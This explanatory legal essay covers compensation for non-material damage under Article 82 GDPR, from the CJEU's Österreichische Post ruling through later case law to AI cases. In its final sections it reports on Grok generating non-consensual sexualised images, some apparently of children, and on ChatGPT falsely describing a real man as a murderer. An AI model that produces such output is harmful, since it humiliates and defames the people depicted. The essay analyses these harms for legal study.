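# Compensation for non-material damage under Article 82 GDPR as a remedy for harm caused by AI

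## The right to compensation and the Austrian Post ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on the handling of information about people. Public authorities enforce it with fines. Article 82 also lets people sue for compensation if a breach of the Regulation has harmed them. Non-financial harm, such as distress or damage to reputation, also qualifies and is called non-material damage. For years national courts disagreed about how serious it had to be to warrant compensation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first ruled on the question on 4 May 2023 in *Österreichische Post*, a case about an algorithm that estimated people's party sympathies and a man who took offence at the estimate it produced for him.

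### An inferred party affinity

From 2017, Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, which also trades in addresses, gathered information on the political affinities of the Austrian population. Its algorithm used social and demographic criteria to define "target group addresses", which the company sold to organisations for targeted advertising. According to an Austrian court decision in the legal database Jusline, the company placed each person in a marketing group and then assigned that person the party affinity it had calculated for the group. It did not ask these people for consent.

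One of them, a lawyer, made an access request, the GDPR procedure for finding out what data a company holds about you. He learned that the Post had recorded him as having a high affinity for the Freedom Party (FPÖ), a right-wing populist party. The company had not passed this on to anyone because he was on the "Robinson list" of people who want no advertising mail, according to the Austrian consumer association VKI (2023). He was still angry, calling the label shameful and damaging to his reputation, and said it had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. He asked the courts for an injunction and €1,000 in compensation. The courts found no harm beyond these temporary feelings.

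The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The party label qualified even though it was a guess and, by the man's account, wrong. He was the data subject, the person the data are about. The Post was the controller because it decided why and how to process the data. If it had hired another firm to run the calculations on its behalf, that firm would have been a processor.

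The company had also infringed the Regulation. Article 9 bars the processing of sensitive data, including political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The Austrian Supreme Court held that a calculated party affinity counts as sensitive data and that processing it without the man's explicit consent was unlawful, the law firm CMS (2023) reported. It made no difference that the figures came from anonymised polls and statistics, according to OBLIN Attorneys at Law's *Preliminary Questions Referred to ECJ*. The privacy lawyer Max Schrems writes in *Legal Analysis* that the company had relied instead on its "legitimate interests", a ground available for ordinary data. Schrems is not neutral, because his organisation, noyb, supported the claimant in Luxembourg free of charge.

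The man won his injunction at every level, but the regional court in Vienna refused him compensation in July 2020. The appeal court agreed that December, holding that Austrian law compensates such harm only above a certain threshold of seriousness and that hurt feelings of this kind fell below it.

### Who can claim, and who pays

Under Article 82(1), anyone harmed by an infringement of the GDPR, financially or otherwise, can claim compensation from the controller or processor.

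Under Article 82(2), any controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage the processing causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or if it acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions.

Paragraph 3 exempts a controller or processor from liability only if it proves that it is not in any way responsible for the event that led to the damage. Arikan (2024), in *Der immaterielle Schaden durch Verletzung der Persönlichkeitsrechte nach Art 82 DSGVO*, a Vienna master's thesis, classes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. The claimant still has to prove the damage but, unlike in an ordinary negligence case, does not have to prove that the defendant was at fault.

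Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 82 cover cases where several parties are liable. Suppose a bank and a credit-scoring firm are both responsible for the same unlawful processing, and a customer suffers €600 in damage. The customer can collect the full €600 from the bank without having to work out which company did what. The bank can then recover the scoring firm's share, which would be €400 if that firm bore two thirds of the responsibility.

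None of these paragraphs defines damage, and none mentions a minimum.

### What the Court of Justice decided

In April 2021 the Austrian Supreme Court paused the case and referred three questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. It asked whether an infringement is enough for compensation or there must also be harm, and whether EU law imposes any further requirements on the amount. It also asked whether a national court may require a consequence "of at least some weight" that goes beyond upset at the infringement itself. The Supreme Court's provisional view was that claimants should be compensated for minor but tangible harm, but not for harm that is completely negligible, such as the unpleasant feelings that typically accompany a breach.

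The Court of Justice's reply mattered beyond the Austrian Post case because its interpretations bind every national court that faces a similar issue. VKI counted ten other references on the subject pending at the Court.

The Court held that an infringement of the GDPR does not by itself give a right to compensation. A claimant must prove an infringement, damage, and a causal link between the two. The Court reasoned that the legislature would have had no reason to mention damage separately if every infringement gave a right to compensation. It found support in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Regulation, which say that processing "could" lead to damage. It also compared neighbouring articles that don't require damage. Anyone can complain to a data protection authority under Article 77 without having suffered damage, and an authority can impose a fine under Article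 83 without showing that any individual was harmed. Unlike those fines, which punish, Article 82 is meant to compensate, although the Court observed that private claims also help to discourage repeat infringements. Österreichische Post has faced both a €16 million fine, which a court upheld in a decision that was not yet final when CMS reported it, and the €1,000 claim in this case.

*Case Law, CJEU, Case C-300/21, Österreichische Post* (2023), a post on the media law blog Inforrm, likened the Court's reasoning to that in *Lloyd v Google*, in which the UK Supreme Court had interpreted an older British data protection statute. The post also noted that the Court did not directly address whether losing control over personal data is damage in itself, although Recital 85 lists "loss of control" among its examples of damage. Later rulings addressed that question.

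The Court of Justice ruled in the claimant's favour on the threshold, holding that national courts may not make compensation depend on the harm reaching a certain degree of seriousness. "Damage" in Article 82 is an autonomous concept of EU law, so it must mean the same thing in every member state, whatever national tort law (the law of civil wrongs) provides. The text contains no threshold. Under Recital 146, courts should interpret damage broadly and in line with the aims of the Regulation, one of which is consistent protection across the Union. A threshold would undermine that aim because each court could set it at a different level, and the same upset might be compensated in one country but not in another.

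In paragraph 50 the Court added that a person who has suffered negative consequences must still demonstrate that those consequences "constitute non-material damage", but it did not say what would demonstrate this. Much of the later argument depends on this requirement.

The GDPR has no rules on how to calculate the amount of compensation, and the Court left the matter to national law within two limits. A country may not treat GDPR claims less favourably than similar domestic claims (the principle of equivalence), and its rules may not make the right practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise (the principle of effectiveness). Compensation must be "full and effective", which the Court took to mean that it covers all the harm actually suffered. It need not include punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant. Arikan finds this part of the ruling extremely thin,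 and the complaint is fair, because the Austrian judges had asked whether anything beyond equivalence and effectiveness applied and the Court answered mainly by repeating those two principles.

EU law therefore defines damage, while national law governs the amount of compensation. Wolfgang Wurmnest (2023) points out in *Damage or no Damage* that the Court did not specify which law governs causation, though he thinks the concept has at least a strong European side. Rules of evidence remain national, which matters a good deal when a claimant must prove a feeling.

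### The argument over mere upset

Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona supported the threshold in his opinion of October 2022. In a case like this, an Advocate General may give the Court an independent opinion before it rules. The opinion does not bind the judges, and they rejected his view on this point.

He accepted that the recitals do not settle the question. But he argued that nothing in the Court's earlier case law extended the principle that non-material damage is compensable to *all* such damage, however slight. Every breach of the GDPR provokes some negative reaction in the person affected, and he thought Article 82 was the wrong instrument for anger or annoyance. Lawsuits over weak and passing emotions would, in his view, be inefficient and awkward for both sides. National legal systems commonly treat small vexations as an unavoidable part of life in society, and people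 left without compensation would still have the Regulation's other remedies. He conceded that the line between mere upset and real damage is hard to draw, and he left national courts to draw it.

If Article 82 requires damage in addition to a breach, and annoyance at the breach counts as damage, then almost everyone who sues will meet the damage requirement.

Schrems replied to the Advocate General's opinion before the judges had ruled. He argued that EU lawmakers include a threshold in the text when they want one. The package travel rules, for example, use the word "substantial" to describe problems, and Article 82 has no such word. Nor, in his view, is there a minimum for financial loss, since a person can sue over a single stolen euro. He also thought the Advocate General's reasoning was circular. The opinion cited German and Austrian judgments in support of a threshold, but those courts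 had taken it from their own older privacy law, which the GDPR was supposed to replace. They were now asking the Court of Justice whether EU law contained the same rule, and the Advocate General was relying on their judgments to say that it did.

Schrems was scathing about the other remedies. He wrote that an injunction cannot undo years of past processing, and that authorities often close complaints without a decision or take years over them. The Advocate General had mentioned that non-profit organisations can bring cases on people's behalf. Schrems answered that noyb was the only one in Europe specialising in such litigation, and that its whole budget would pay for five to ten civil cases a year at best.

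Schrems used comparisons to explain the harm. He argued that most people would rather lose a €500 phone than see all their private messages posted online, and that a person wrongly marked as a bad credit risk feels humiliated when a phone company refuses them a basic contract. Calling someone a Nazi in public can lead to damages for defamation, so he saw no reason to treat an official-looking list of likely supporters of an extremist party as trivial. He accepted that some breaches, such as failing to appoint a data protection officer or leaving gaps in internal paperwork, usually harm nobody. He also expected awards to be modest, rarely more than a few hundred euros. The claimant's submission to the Court, which noyb (2022) published, similarly said that small damage calls for small compensation.

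The Court of Justice shared one of these objections, that a threshold left to national judges would vary from court to court. But its own solution can be criticized on much the same ground. National judges may no longer ask whether the harm was serious, but the judgment gives them no test for deciding whether it was damage at all. Jonas Knetsch, a legal scholar whom Wurmnest quotes, called the judgment "rather disappointing" and doubted that national judges had learned anything from it.

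Wurmnest, a professor of private law in Hamburg, agrees about the gap but defends the rest of the ruling. He argues that separating infringement from damage is elementary tort law, and that the refusal to require punitive damages matches what the Court had already held on claims for breaches of competition law. He does not think every bad feeling after a breach deserves compensation, because the damage condition would then be meaningless. Since the Court ruled out a seriousness threshold, he proposes looking at the kind of data involved and the objective consequences for the person, who would have to show a "real and certain emotional harm". This test is workable, but it partly restores the threshold, since a judge who finds the data trivial and the consequences slight will presumably find no certain harm.

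Austrian scholars have debated whether courts should assume damage wherever the breach is of a type that normally causes it. Arikan reports that Hafner-Thomic proposed this. Zöchling objects that in practice it would hardly differ from paying for the infringement alone, which the Court had just ruled out, and Arikan agrees. Zöchling also doubts that removing the threshold changes much for a person suing alone, whose trivial harm might now be worth a few euros or a few tens of euros instead of nothing. It matters more in a representative action, where a qualified body sues for many people at once. At €20 each, 100,000 people have a claim worth €2 million, which a threshold would have reduced to zero.

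The Court of Justice does not decide the dispute itself, according to its press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), so the man's claim for €1,000 went back to the Austrian Supreme Court. The judges could no longer dismiss his feelings as too slight to matter, as the appeal court had done, but they could still find that offence at a label nobody else had seen was not damage.

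The result was hard to predict from Austrian precedent. In a case that Janisch (2023) cites, a court in Feldkirch awarded €800 and the appeal court in Innsbruck decided otherwise. But in June 2021, two months after referring its questions to the Court of Justice, the Supreme Court upheld an award of €500 to Schrems, whose access request Facebook had not properly answered. He was "massively annoyed" at having had no control over his data for a long time. The court held that this was noticeable, objectively understandable harm and that he did not need to show any psychological impairment.

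In this case, software produced a statement about a man from data about other people. Nothing was stolen, nobody lost money, and no outsider saw the result. Much of the harm that people attribute to AI systems is similar. A chatbot may falsely state that a real person committed a crime, or a scoring model may give an applicant a low score without the applicant ever learning why. The victim may be distressed, exposed or unfairly treated without any injury or financial loss, and liability rules designed for physical injury and property damage offer little help. Under Article 82, such a person does not have to show that the harm was serious, but they do need an infringement of the GDPR and enough evidence to persuade a national judge that what they felt was damage.

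## What later rulings accept as damage, and what courts pay

After *Österreichische Post*, claimants had to prove non-material damage, but national judges had no test for recognising it. The Court of Justice has since supplied much of that test in cases about stolen, misdirected and withheld data. Although none of these cases involved AI, they largely determine whether someone can claim compensation when an AI system has caused worry or humiliation but no financial loss.

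### Fear of misuse

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that fear of data misuse can itself be non-material damage, provided the national court finds the fear well founded. The case followed a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite, which became public in July 2019. The hackers had put data on more than six million people online. One of them sued for about €510 over her fear that someone would misuse her data, without claiming that anyone already had.

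Six weeks later, the Court set a limit in *MediaMarktSaturn*, holding that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not give a right to compensation. Staff at a German electronics shop had handed a customer's new appliance to the wrong man, together with paperwork showing the customer's address, employer, income and bank details. They recovered everything within about half an hour, and nothing suggested that the man had read the papers, but the customer worried that he might have copied them. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, adopted the same rule in the headnote to *VI ZR 186/22* (2025).

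In 2018 someone stole a laptop from the city hall in Gladsaxe, Denmark, containing a spreadsheet of data on about 20,000 citizens. Four of them sued, describing fear and other negative feelings. Denmark's Supreme Court rejected their claims (Højesteret, *No basis for compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation*, 2025). There was no sign that any outsider had seen the spreadsheet, and the four had no evidence of damage beyond their own accounts. The judges did not consider the fear well founded, given the nature of the spreadsheet and the circumstances of the theft.

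So even a mild fear can qualify as damage if there is good reason for it, and intensity alone may not be enough. Someone who fears that a language model has memorised their medical history would presumably need some evidence that the model can reproduce it.

### Annoyance and humiliation

In the next case, a man applied for a job at a German bank, Quirin Privatbank, through a professional networking site. A bank employee wrote to say that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to the wrong person, a former colleague of the applicant. The colleague forwarded it to him and asked whether he was looking for a job. The applicant said he feared that word would reach competitors and employers, and felt humiliated because another person knew he had failed in a pay negotiation. The trial court awarded him €1,000. The appeal court in Frankfurt overturned the award, holding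 that he had not shown specific harm and that humiliation would not count as damage anyway.

The Bundesgerichtshof, which regarded annoyance, worry and similar feelings as part of the "general risk of life", asked the Court of Justice whether they could count as non-material damage. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), the Court answered that they can, even though everyday life produces the same feelings. The claimant must show that he has them, "with their negative consequences", because of the infringement.

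That largely settles the argument over mere upset against the Advocate General's 2022 position. But if the feeling is itself the damage, it is unclear what further "negative consequences" it must have, and a sceptical judge could use that phrase to bring back something like a threshold. The Court's formal answer also covers only feelings about an unauthorised transmission of data to a third party, whereas the man in *Österreichische Post* was upset by a label that the company never shared with anyone else. Transmission is only an example in the reasoning of *Quirin Privatbank*, so that reasoning probably extends to a case like his, but the Court has not said so.

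### A refused access request

A man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician. Thirteen days later he asked what data the company held about him, according to the Court's press release, *Ein Antrag auf Auskunft über die eigenen personenbezogenen Daten kann als missbräuchlich* (2026). The company refused, citing public reports that he systematically made such requests in order to claim compensation afterwards. He repeated the request and added a claim for compensation, and the company asked a court to declare that it owed him nothing.

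In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) the Court of Justice gave companies a defence against such claimants. Even a first request can be abusive if the person makes it only to create a claim for compensation. The company must prove that intention, and may cite a record of many requests followed by demands for money. A claimant who handed over his data for that purpose also breaks the causal link between the infringement and his damage.

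The rest of the ruling helps honest claimants. Article 82(2) refers to damage caused by processing, so the whole article arguably covered only harm from processing. The Bundesgerichtshof had left the point open in 2024. The Court of Justice observed that Article 82(1) does not mention processing, and that a company which refuses access usually infringes the Regulation by doing nothing with the data. Such a refusal can therefore support a claim by itself. In *8 AZR 308/24 (A)* (2025), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) had paused one such claim, a man's suit over his right of access, until the Court of Justice answered a different German reference.

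The Court also held that non-material damage includes a person's uncertainty about whether someone has processed their data, as long as the person proves that uncertainty and did not cause it. This may be the most useful point in the ruling for people affected by AI, who seldom know whether a company has scored them with a model or trained one on their posts. An access request is their main way to find out. If the company unlawfully refuses to answer, it infringes the GDPR, and the resulting uncertainty can count as damage.

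Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 258/24* (2025) describes a more extreme case of manufactured claims, which is now before the Court. A man used a web crawler to find sites that loaded fonts from Google's servers, which sends each visitor's IP address to the United States. A second program then visited the sites on his behalf. He and his lawyer sent more than 100,000 letters offering to drop the matter for €170, which would have brought in over €17 million if everyone had paid. One site owner paid, read about the scheme in the press and sued to get his money back.

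The Bundesgerichtshof asked whether someone who deliberately provokes an infringement can suffer damage from it, and whether a court may reject the claim as abusive. *Brillen Rottler* strongly suggests answers in the site owner's favour on both questions. The Bundesgerichtshof also asked whether an IP address is personal data when only a third party, such as the internet provider, could identify the visitor. The reference still appears to be pending.

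### Whether loss of control is damage or only causes it

Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people fed random phone numbers into Facebook's contact-import tool. The tool matched the numbers to profiles, even if users had hidden them, and in April 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. One user had made his number visible only to himself but had left on a default setting that let anyone find him by it. He sued for at least €1,000. The regional court in Bonn awarded him €250, but the appeal court in Cologne awarded nothing, because it did not regard loss of control as damage and found that his account of his anxiety consisted of stock phrases.

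The Bundesgerichtshof overturned that decision in *VI ZR 10/24* (2024). It held that even a brief loss of control over one's data can be non-material damage, without any misuse or other noticeable consequence.

The Bundesgerichtshof repeated its loss-of-control rule in November 2025, in case VI ZR 396/24. A music streaming service had ended its contract with a processor, which promised by email to delete the users' data the next day. The processor instead moved the data to a test environment, and the data was later offered for sale on the darknet. Courts in Dresden had rejected a user's claim, partly because his email address had already leaked elsewhere. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed. It held that every further theft deepens the loss of control and that earlier leaks can affect only the amount of compensation. The claimant did not strictly need the loss-of-control rule, because the thieves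 had already misused his data by offering it for sale.

Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), written from the defence side, rejects the judgment in almost every respect. Its main argument is that loss of control can cause damage but is not damage itself, so the claimant still has to prove damage such as fear. It relies on the wording of *Quirin Privatbank*, where the Court of Justice wrote that loss of control may be enough "to cause" non-material damage. The French, Italian and Spanish versions use the same construction. The firm also argues that the German approach would compensate the most minor incident without evidence of any consequence, and that nobody can lose control of the same data twice.

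The German judges had considered the point about wording. According to *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026), they answered that the Court of Justice has also said that the legislature meant to include "mere loss of control" among the types of damage, and that a claimant need not show additional tangible consequences. If loss of control were only a cause, the damage would have to be some stage between the loss and its tangible consequences, and it is hard to say what that would be.

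The Bundesgerichtshof has the stronger argument, particularly since *Brillen Rottler*, where the Court of Justice ruled that non-material damage "encompasses" loss of control. Allnutt and Becker, of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, also read that ruling as support for the German position. But the Court again required the claimant to have "actually suffered such damage", which the critics can still cite. A regional court in Erfurt had asked the Court the question directly in a case against Meta, but the reference was withdrawn in February 2026. The Bundesgerichtshof has refused to refer the question. DAC Beachcroft concedes that critics of this refusal have an arguable point because the earlier rulings are ambiguous.

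Lower German courts are not bound by the Bundesgerichtshof's view, and Clyde & Co cites a Bremen court that rejected a darknet claim because the claimant had not explained what his loss of control consisted of. If loss of control is itself damage, everyone in a leaked database has a claim on much the same facts, whereas if it is only a cause of damage, each person has to persuade a judge about their own feelings.

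Allnutt and Becker note that it also remains unclear whether people can lose control over data they have already made public. The answer will matter to anyone whose public posts an AI company has collected for training.

### Who has to prove what

Claimants must prove everything except fault, but an outsider would often find it impossible to prove an infringement because the evidence is inside the company. Article 5(2) helps by requiring the controller to be able to show that it complies with the Regulation's basic principles, including security. In the Bulgarian tax case, the Court of Justice held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must show its measures were appropriate. In practice, the claimant points to the leak and the company has to produce its security records. A developer with no record of how it tested or secured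 an AI system would have difficulty defending itself.

Article 5(2) does not help claimants prove damage or causation. A claimant who blames a leak for spam emails may struggle to show which leak the sender used. Clyde & Co argues that a person whose address had already leaked cannot prove causation. The Bundesgerichtshof was more lenient in the streaming case, holding that the earlier leaks did not break the link between the new infringement and the claimant's fear of further misuse.

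Under Article 82(3), a controller is exempt from liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly. The tax agency was not exempt merely because criminals had carried out the attack. It had to show that no breach of its own duties had contributed to the damage. In *juris* (2024), a legal database company had kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it. The Court held that the company could not avoid liability simply by blaming an employee who had ignored instructions.

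A company also cannot easily avoid liability by blaming a contractor. The streaming service had accepted its processor's promise to delete the data and asked for confirmation only after more than three years. The Bundesgerichtshof considered this at least slightly negligent and held that the service remained responsible even after the contract had ended. A company that gives customer data to an AI supplier acting as its processor should expect the same treatment.

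### What courts pay

National law governs the amount of compensation, but the Court of Justice has ruled out several ways of adjusting it. The Court held in *Quirin Privatbank* that judges may not consider how much the controller was at fault, because Article 82 serves only to compensate. Courts also may not increase the award because a single processing operation involved several infringements, or reduce it because the claimant has also won an injunction, which only prevents future harm.

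The Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that an apology can be enough compensation if national law allows it and the apology makes up for the harm in full. The case concerned a Latvian journalist whom a consumer protection agency had imitated in a video without his consent. Someone who objects to an AI-generated likeness could therefore win their case but receive only an apology.

The best-known figure for mere loss of control is €100. In the Facebook case, the Bundesgerichtshof saw no legal objection to compensation of about that size, as the law firm Loschelder (2024) reported. This was guidance for the Cologne court on the facts of that case, not a national tariff. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, considered €250 appropriate for loss of control through third-party tracking tools that processed data without proper consent. In Denmark, a woman won about €335 and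 appealed for more after a municipality mistakenly sent her health information to a third party, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 17 Sep* (2025). The lawyer who wrote the Google Fonts letters cited German awards of up to €2,500, but he had an incentive to choose the highest figure he could find.

Two awards against the European Commission that are often discussed alongside Article 82 cases were not made under that article. EU institutions have their own data protection law, Regulation 2018/1725, and claims against them follow the EU's rules on its non-contractual liability.

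The smaller award went to Thomas Bindl, who had used his Facebook account to sign up for an event on a Commission website. The site sent his IP address to Meta in the United States without a valid legal basis. Arthur Cox's *All the small things* explains that he asked for €400 for loss of control over his data and €800 for the Commission's failure to respect his right of access. In January 2025 the General Court, the EU court that hears such claims first, awarded the €400 but nothing for the access claim. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* describes the ruling as under appeal to the Court of Justice, which does not appear to have decided it yet.

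The larger award was €50,000. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, issued a press release accusing a Greek scientist of fraud in an EU-funded project. The release did not name her but gave her age, gender and nationality, the size of her grant and the fact that her father worked at the university. Greek courts later found her innocent of all allegations. She had sought €1.1 million, according to MLex's *EU court rehears Greek scientist's privacy complaint against EU Commission* (2025). *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* (Wahl, 2025) reports that the General Court found that OLAF had processed her data unlawfully, violated the presumption of innocence and breached its duty of impartiality. She had proved harm to her reputation, career and health.

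In *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the ruling to encourage larger claims. The ruling is a weak precedent for Article 82 because the sum also covers breaches unrelated to data protection. Still, of these cases, it is the closest to one in which a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime. The award was 500 times the German figure for loss of control alone, and much of the difference must come from the harm the claimant could prove.

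### The threshold question in the UK

In Britain the threshold of seriousness is still in dispute. In 2019 Paymaster, a pension administrator that trades as Equiniti, posted annual benefit statements for Sussex police officers to out-of-date addresses. The statements showed dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. The 432 claimants, all current or former officers, seek compensation for distress from fearing that their data would be misused, and in some cases for psychiatric injury. The High Court let 14 claimants continue because they had an arguable case that someone had opened the envelope and read the contents, and it struck out the rest.

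The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025). It held that the officers could allege an infringement without proving that anyone had read the statements, and that EU data protection law has no threshold of seriousness. According to Legal Futures' *The future of data protection claims after Farley*, modest emotional harm can qualify if it is objectively well founded, and courts will have to assess each officer's case individually. Many of the claims could still fail at that stage, as the Danish ones did.

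Paymaster appealed to the UK Supreme Court on the compensation point, arguing that trivial breaches cannot attract compensation (Law360, *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*). *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes what businesses fear if Paymaster loses. Since Brexit, British courts may take account of new rulings from the EU's Court of Justice but need not follow them. The judges heard the case on 7 and 8 October 2026. Two days later, the court's page for *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) listed it as awaiting judgment, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

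## AI-generated content and automated decisions: the Grok and Uber cases

Most of the claims so far concerned data that somebody leaked, misdirected or withheld. An AI system can also harm people by generating new content about them, such as an image or a false accusation, or by making a decision about them. In 2026 a Dutch court and the Dutch data protection authority each found infringements of this kind. The victims received no compensation in either case, because the claimant in court had not asked for damages and the authority has no power to award them.

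### The Dutch judgment on Grok

In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of his social network, X, could edit images posted there with Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. Many used it to undress people in photographs without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two companies that run X. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) of 26 March granted almost everything the foundation had asked for.

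The court first had to decide whether it could hear a case against an American company. The GDPR lets people sue a controller in the country where they live, so it mattered whether xAI was a controller. The judge relied on xAI's own privacy policy, which describes the company as the controller for the personal data of Dutch residents. The legal test is who decides why and how the data are processed, but the judgment does not analyse this for a stranger's photograph processed by Grok. xAI would find it hard to deny what its policy says, but another judge might want a fuller analysis, because companies write such policies mainly for their users and not for the people in users' pictures.

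*Russmedia*, a Court of Justice ruling of December 2025, provides stronger support. It treated the operator of an online marketplace as a joint controller of an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, writes that the Amsterdam court applied the same logic. This overstates the link, since the Amsterdam judgment never cites *Russmedia*. But she is right that Grok is the easier case, because it generates the image itself, whereas the marketplace hosted what a user had written.

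xAI and X said they shared Offlimits's aims and had tightened their safeguards in January. But on 9 March, three days before the hearing, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person. Grok did not check whether that person had consented, and nobody disputed that it had processed the person's data. The judge provisionally concluded that the video infringed the GDPR but did not say which article.

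The companies also argued that the user makes the image and Grok is merely a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, notes that X and xAI must prevent such output even though third parties write the prompts. This duty is enough for an injunction, but a claim for damages would depend on the liability question the judge left open.

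The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their express consent. It also banned material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law, and barred the X companies from offering Grok on the network while xAI breaks the rules. Each defendant faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban on undressing applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the people in the images live. Any penalties would go to Offlimits, not to the people in the images.

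### Real and invented people

The two bans have different legal bases. Offlimits relied on the GDPR for images of real people. For child abuse material, it relied on ordinary Dutch tort law because, as the judge observed, a system can also generate images of people who do not exist. An invented person has no personal data for the GDPR to protect. The judge held that helping to generate child abuse material breaches unwritten standards of proper conduct, which Dutch tort law enforces.

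Under Article 82, a woman can bring a claim over a photograph of her that Grok has altered, but not over a degrading image that shows no identifiable person, even if it distresses her. If the developer unlawfully used her photographs for training, she might have a separate claim, but she would have to prove harm from the training, which is likely to be harder than proving harm from an image of herself.

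A real person seeking compensation can use the judgment mainly to show an infringement, the first condition, although its findings are provisional and do not bind a court hearing a full damages case. Damage should rarely be hard to prove, because the Court of Justice has accepted that humiliation over a misdirected message about a salary can count, and a sexualised image on a public network is far worse.

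Causation and responsibility would probably be the hardest issues to settle, because a user asked for the image. The exemption in Article 82(3) is narrow, and it would be strange if a user's request automatically excused the company whose software carried it out. If the user also counts as a controller, the victim can still collect the full sum from xAI, which helps when the user is anonymous or has no money.

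Offlimits's case was easier to bring because it did not seek damages. Dutch law sets lighter requirements for some non-financial claims in the public interest, so the foundation did not have to name victims or show how many it represented. A victim who wants money must bring a separate claim. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no such claim and no appeal against the judgment.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

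Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is seeking compensation in the High Court in London over images generated by Grok. In January 2026 she criticised the use of AI to undress women in images, and within days users were generating sexualised images of her. According to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), she filed her claim on 3 June and wants to establish that companies can be liable for how they design AI systems.

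JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that Asato claims compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after Brexit, and damages for misuse of private information, a separate English tort. She alleges that xAI breached the basic principles of data protection, the requirement to have a legal ground for processing data, the rules on sensitive data, the right to object and the duty to build data protection into a product's design. She also wants an order requiring xAI to delete the images and stop Grok from generating others or training on her data.

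She argues that xAI is the controller because of the decisions it made about Grok. Her lawyers say that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, included the instruction to "assume good intent" and placed no restrictions on sexual content involving adults. They also say that one video contained elements no user had requested. If she proves this, it will be hard to describe Grok as a tool that only did what its users wanted.

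xAI, now called SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company has removed the images that broke its terms. It says reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining ones as fictitious, so that Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It also denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

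The argument about fiction is aimed at the privacy tort and would help the company less under the GDPR. A fake image can still be personal data, like the wrong party label in *Österreichische Post*, and a woman can feel humiliated by an image that everyone knows is fake. The argument about prompts matters more for Article 82. Users decide whom to target and what to ask for, but several parties can be controllers of the same processing without having equal roles, as the Court of Justice held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a pre-Brexit case about Facebook pages. xAI chose how Grok would turn a photograph and a request into an image, and which requests it would refuse, so xAI looks like at least a joint controller.

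No British judge has decided the point. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* (2026) describes English data protection law as untested on the output of generative AI, and says that similar claims are waiting. Evidence may also be a problem, as Asato's solicitor, Lucie Audibert, says in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* (2026) that her team has very limited information about how Grok works. The controller's duty to show compliance shifts some of that burden to xAI. In February the British data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), announced an investigation into the legal bases, design choices and safeguards behind Grok, whose findings could also help.

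The UK Supreme Court's pending decision on a threshold of seriousness should make little difference to the Asato claim. Publishing sexualised images of an identifiable woman without her consent would meet any threshold a court is likely to adopt.

### False statements by chatbots

In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely said that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb complained on his behalf to the data protection authority in Norway, where the GDPR also applies.

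The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate and the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate given the purposes of the processing. If OpenAI is the controller of ChatGPT's answer, the falsehood in it can be an infringement even if no data were leaked or stolen.

How often a chatbot's false statements infringe the article depends on how one reads it. If the first requirement applies on its own, every false statement about an identifiable person is an infringement. If the reference to reasonable steps qualifies that requirement, a company infringes only when it has done too little to prevent or correct the error. The second reading fits better with a technology that produces text by predicting likely words and cannot avoid all mistakes, but the company would still have to show what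 steps it took.

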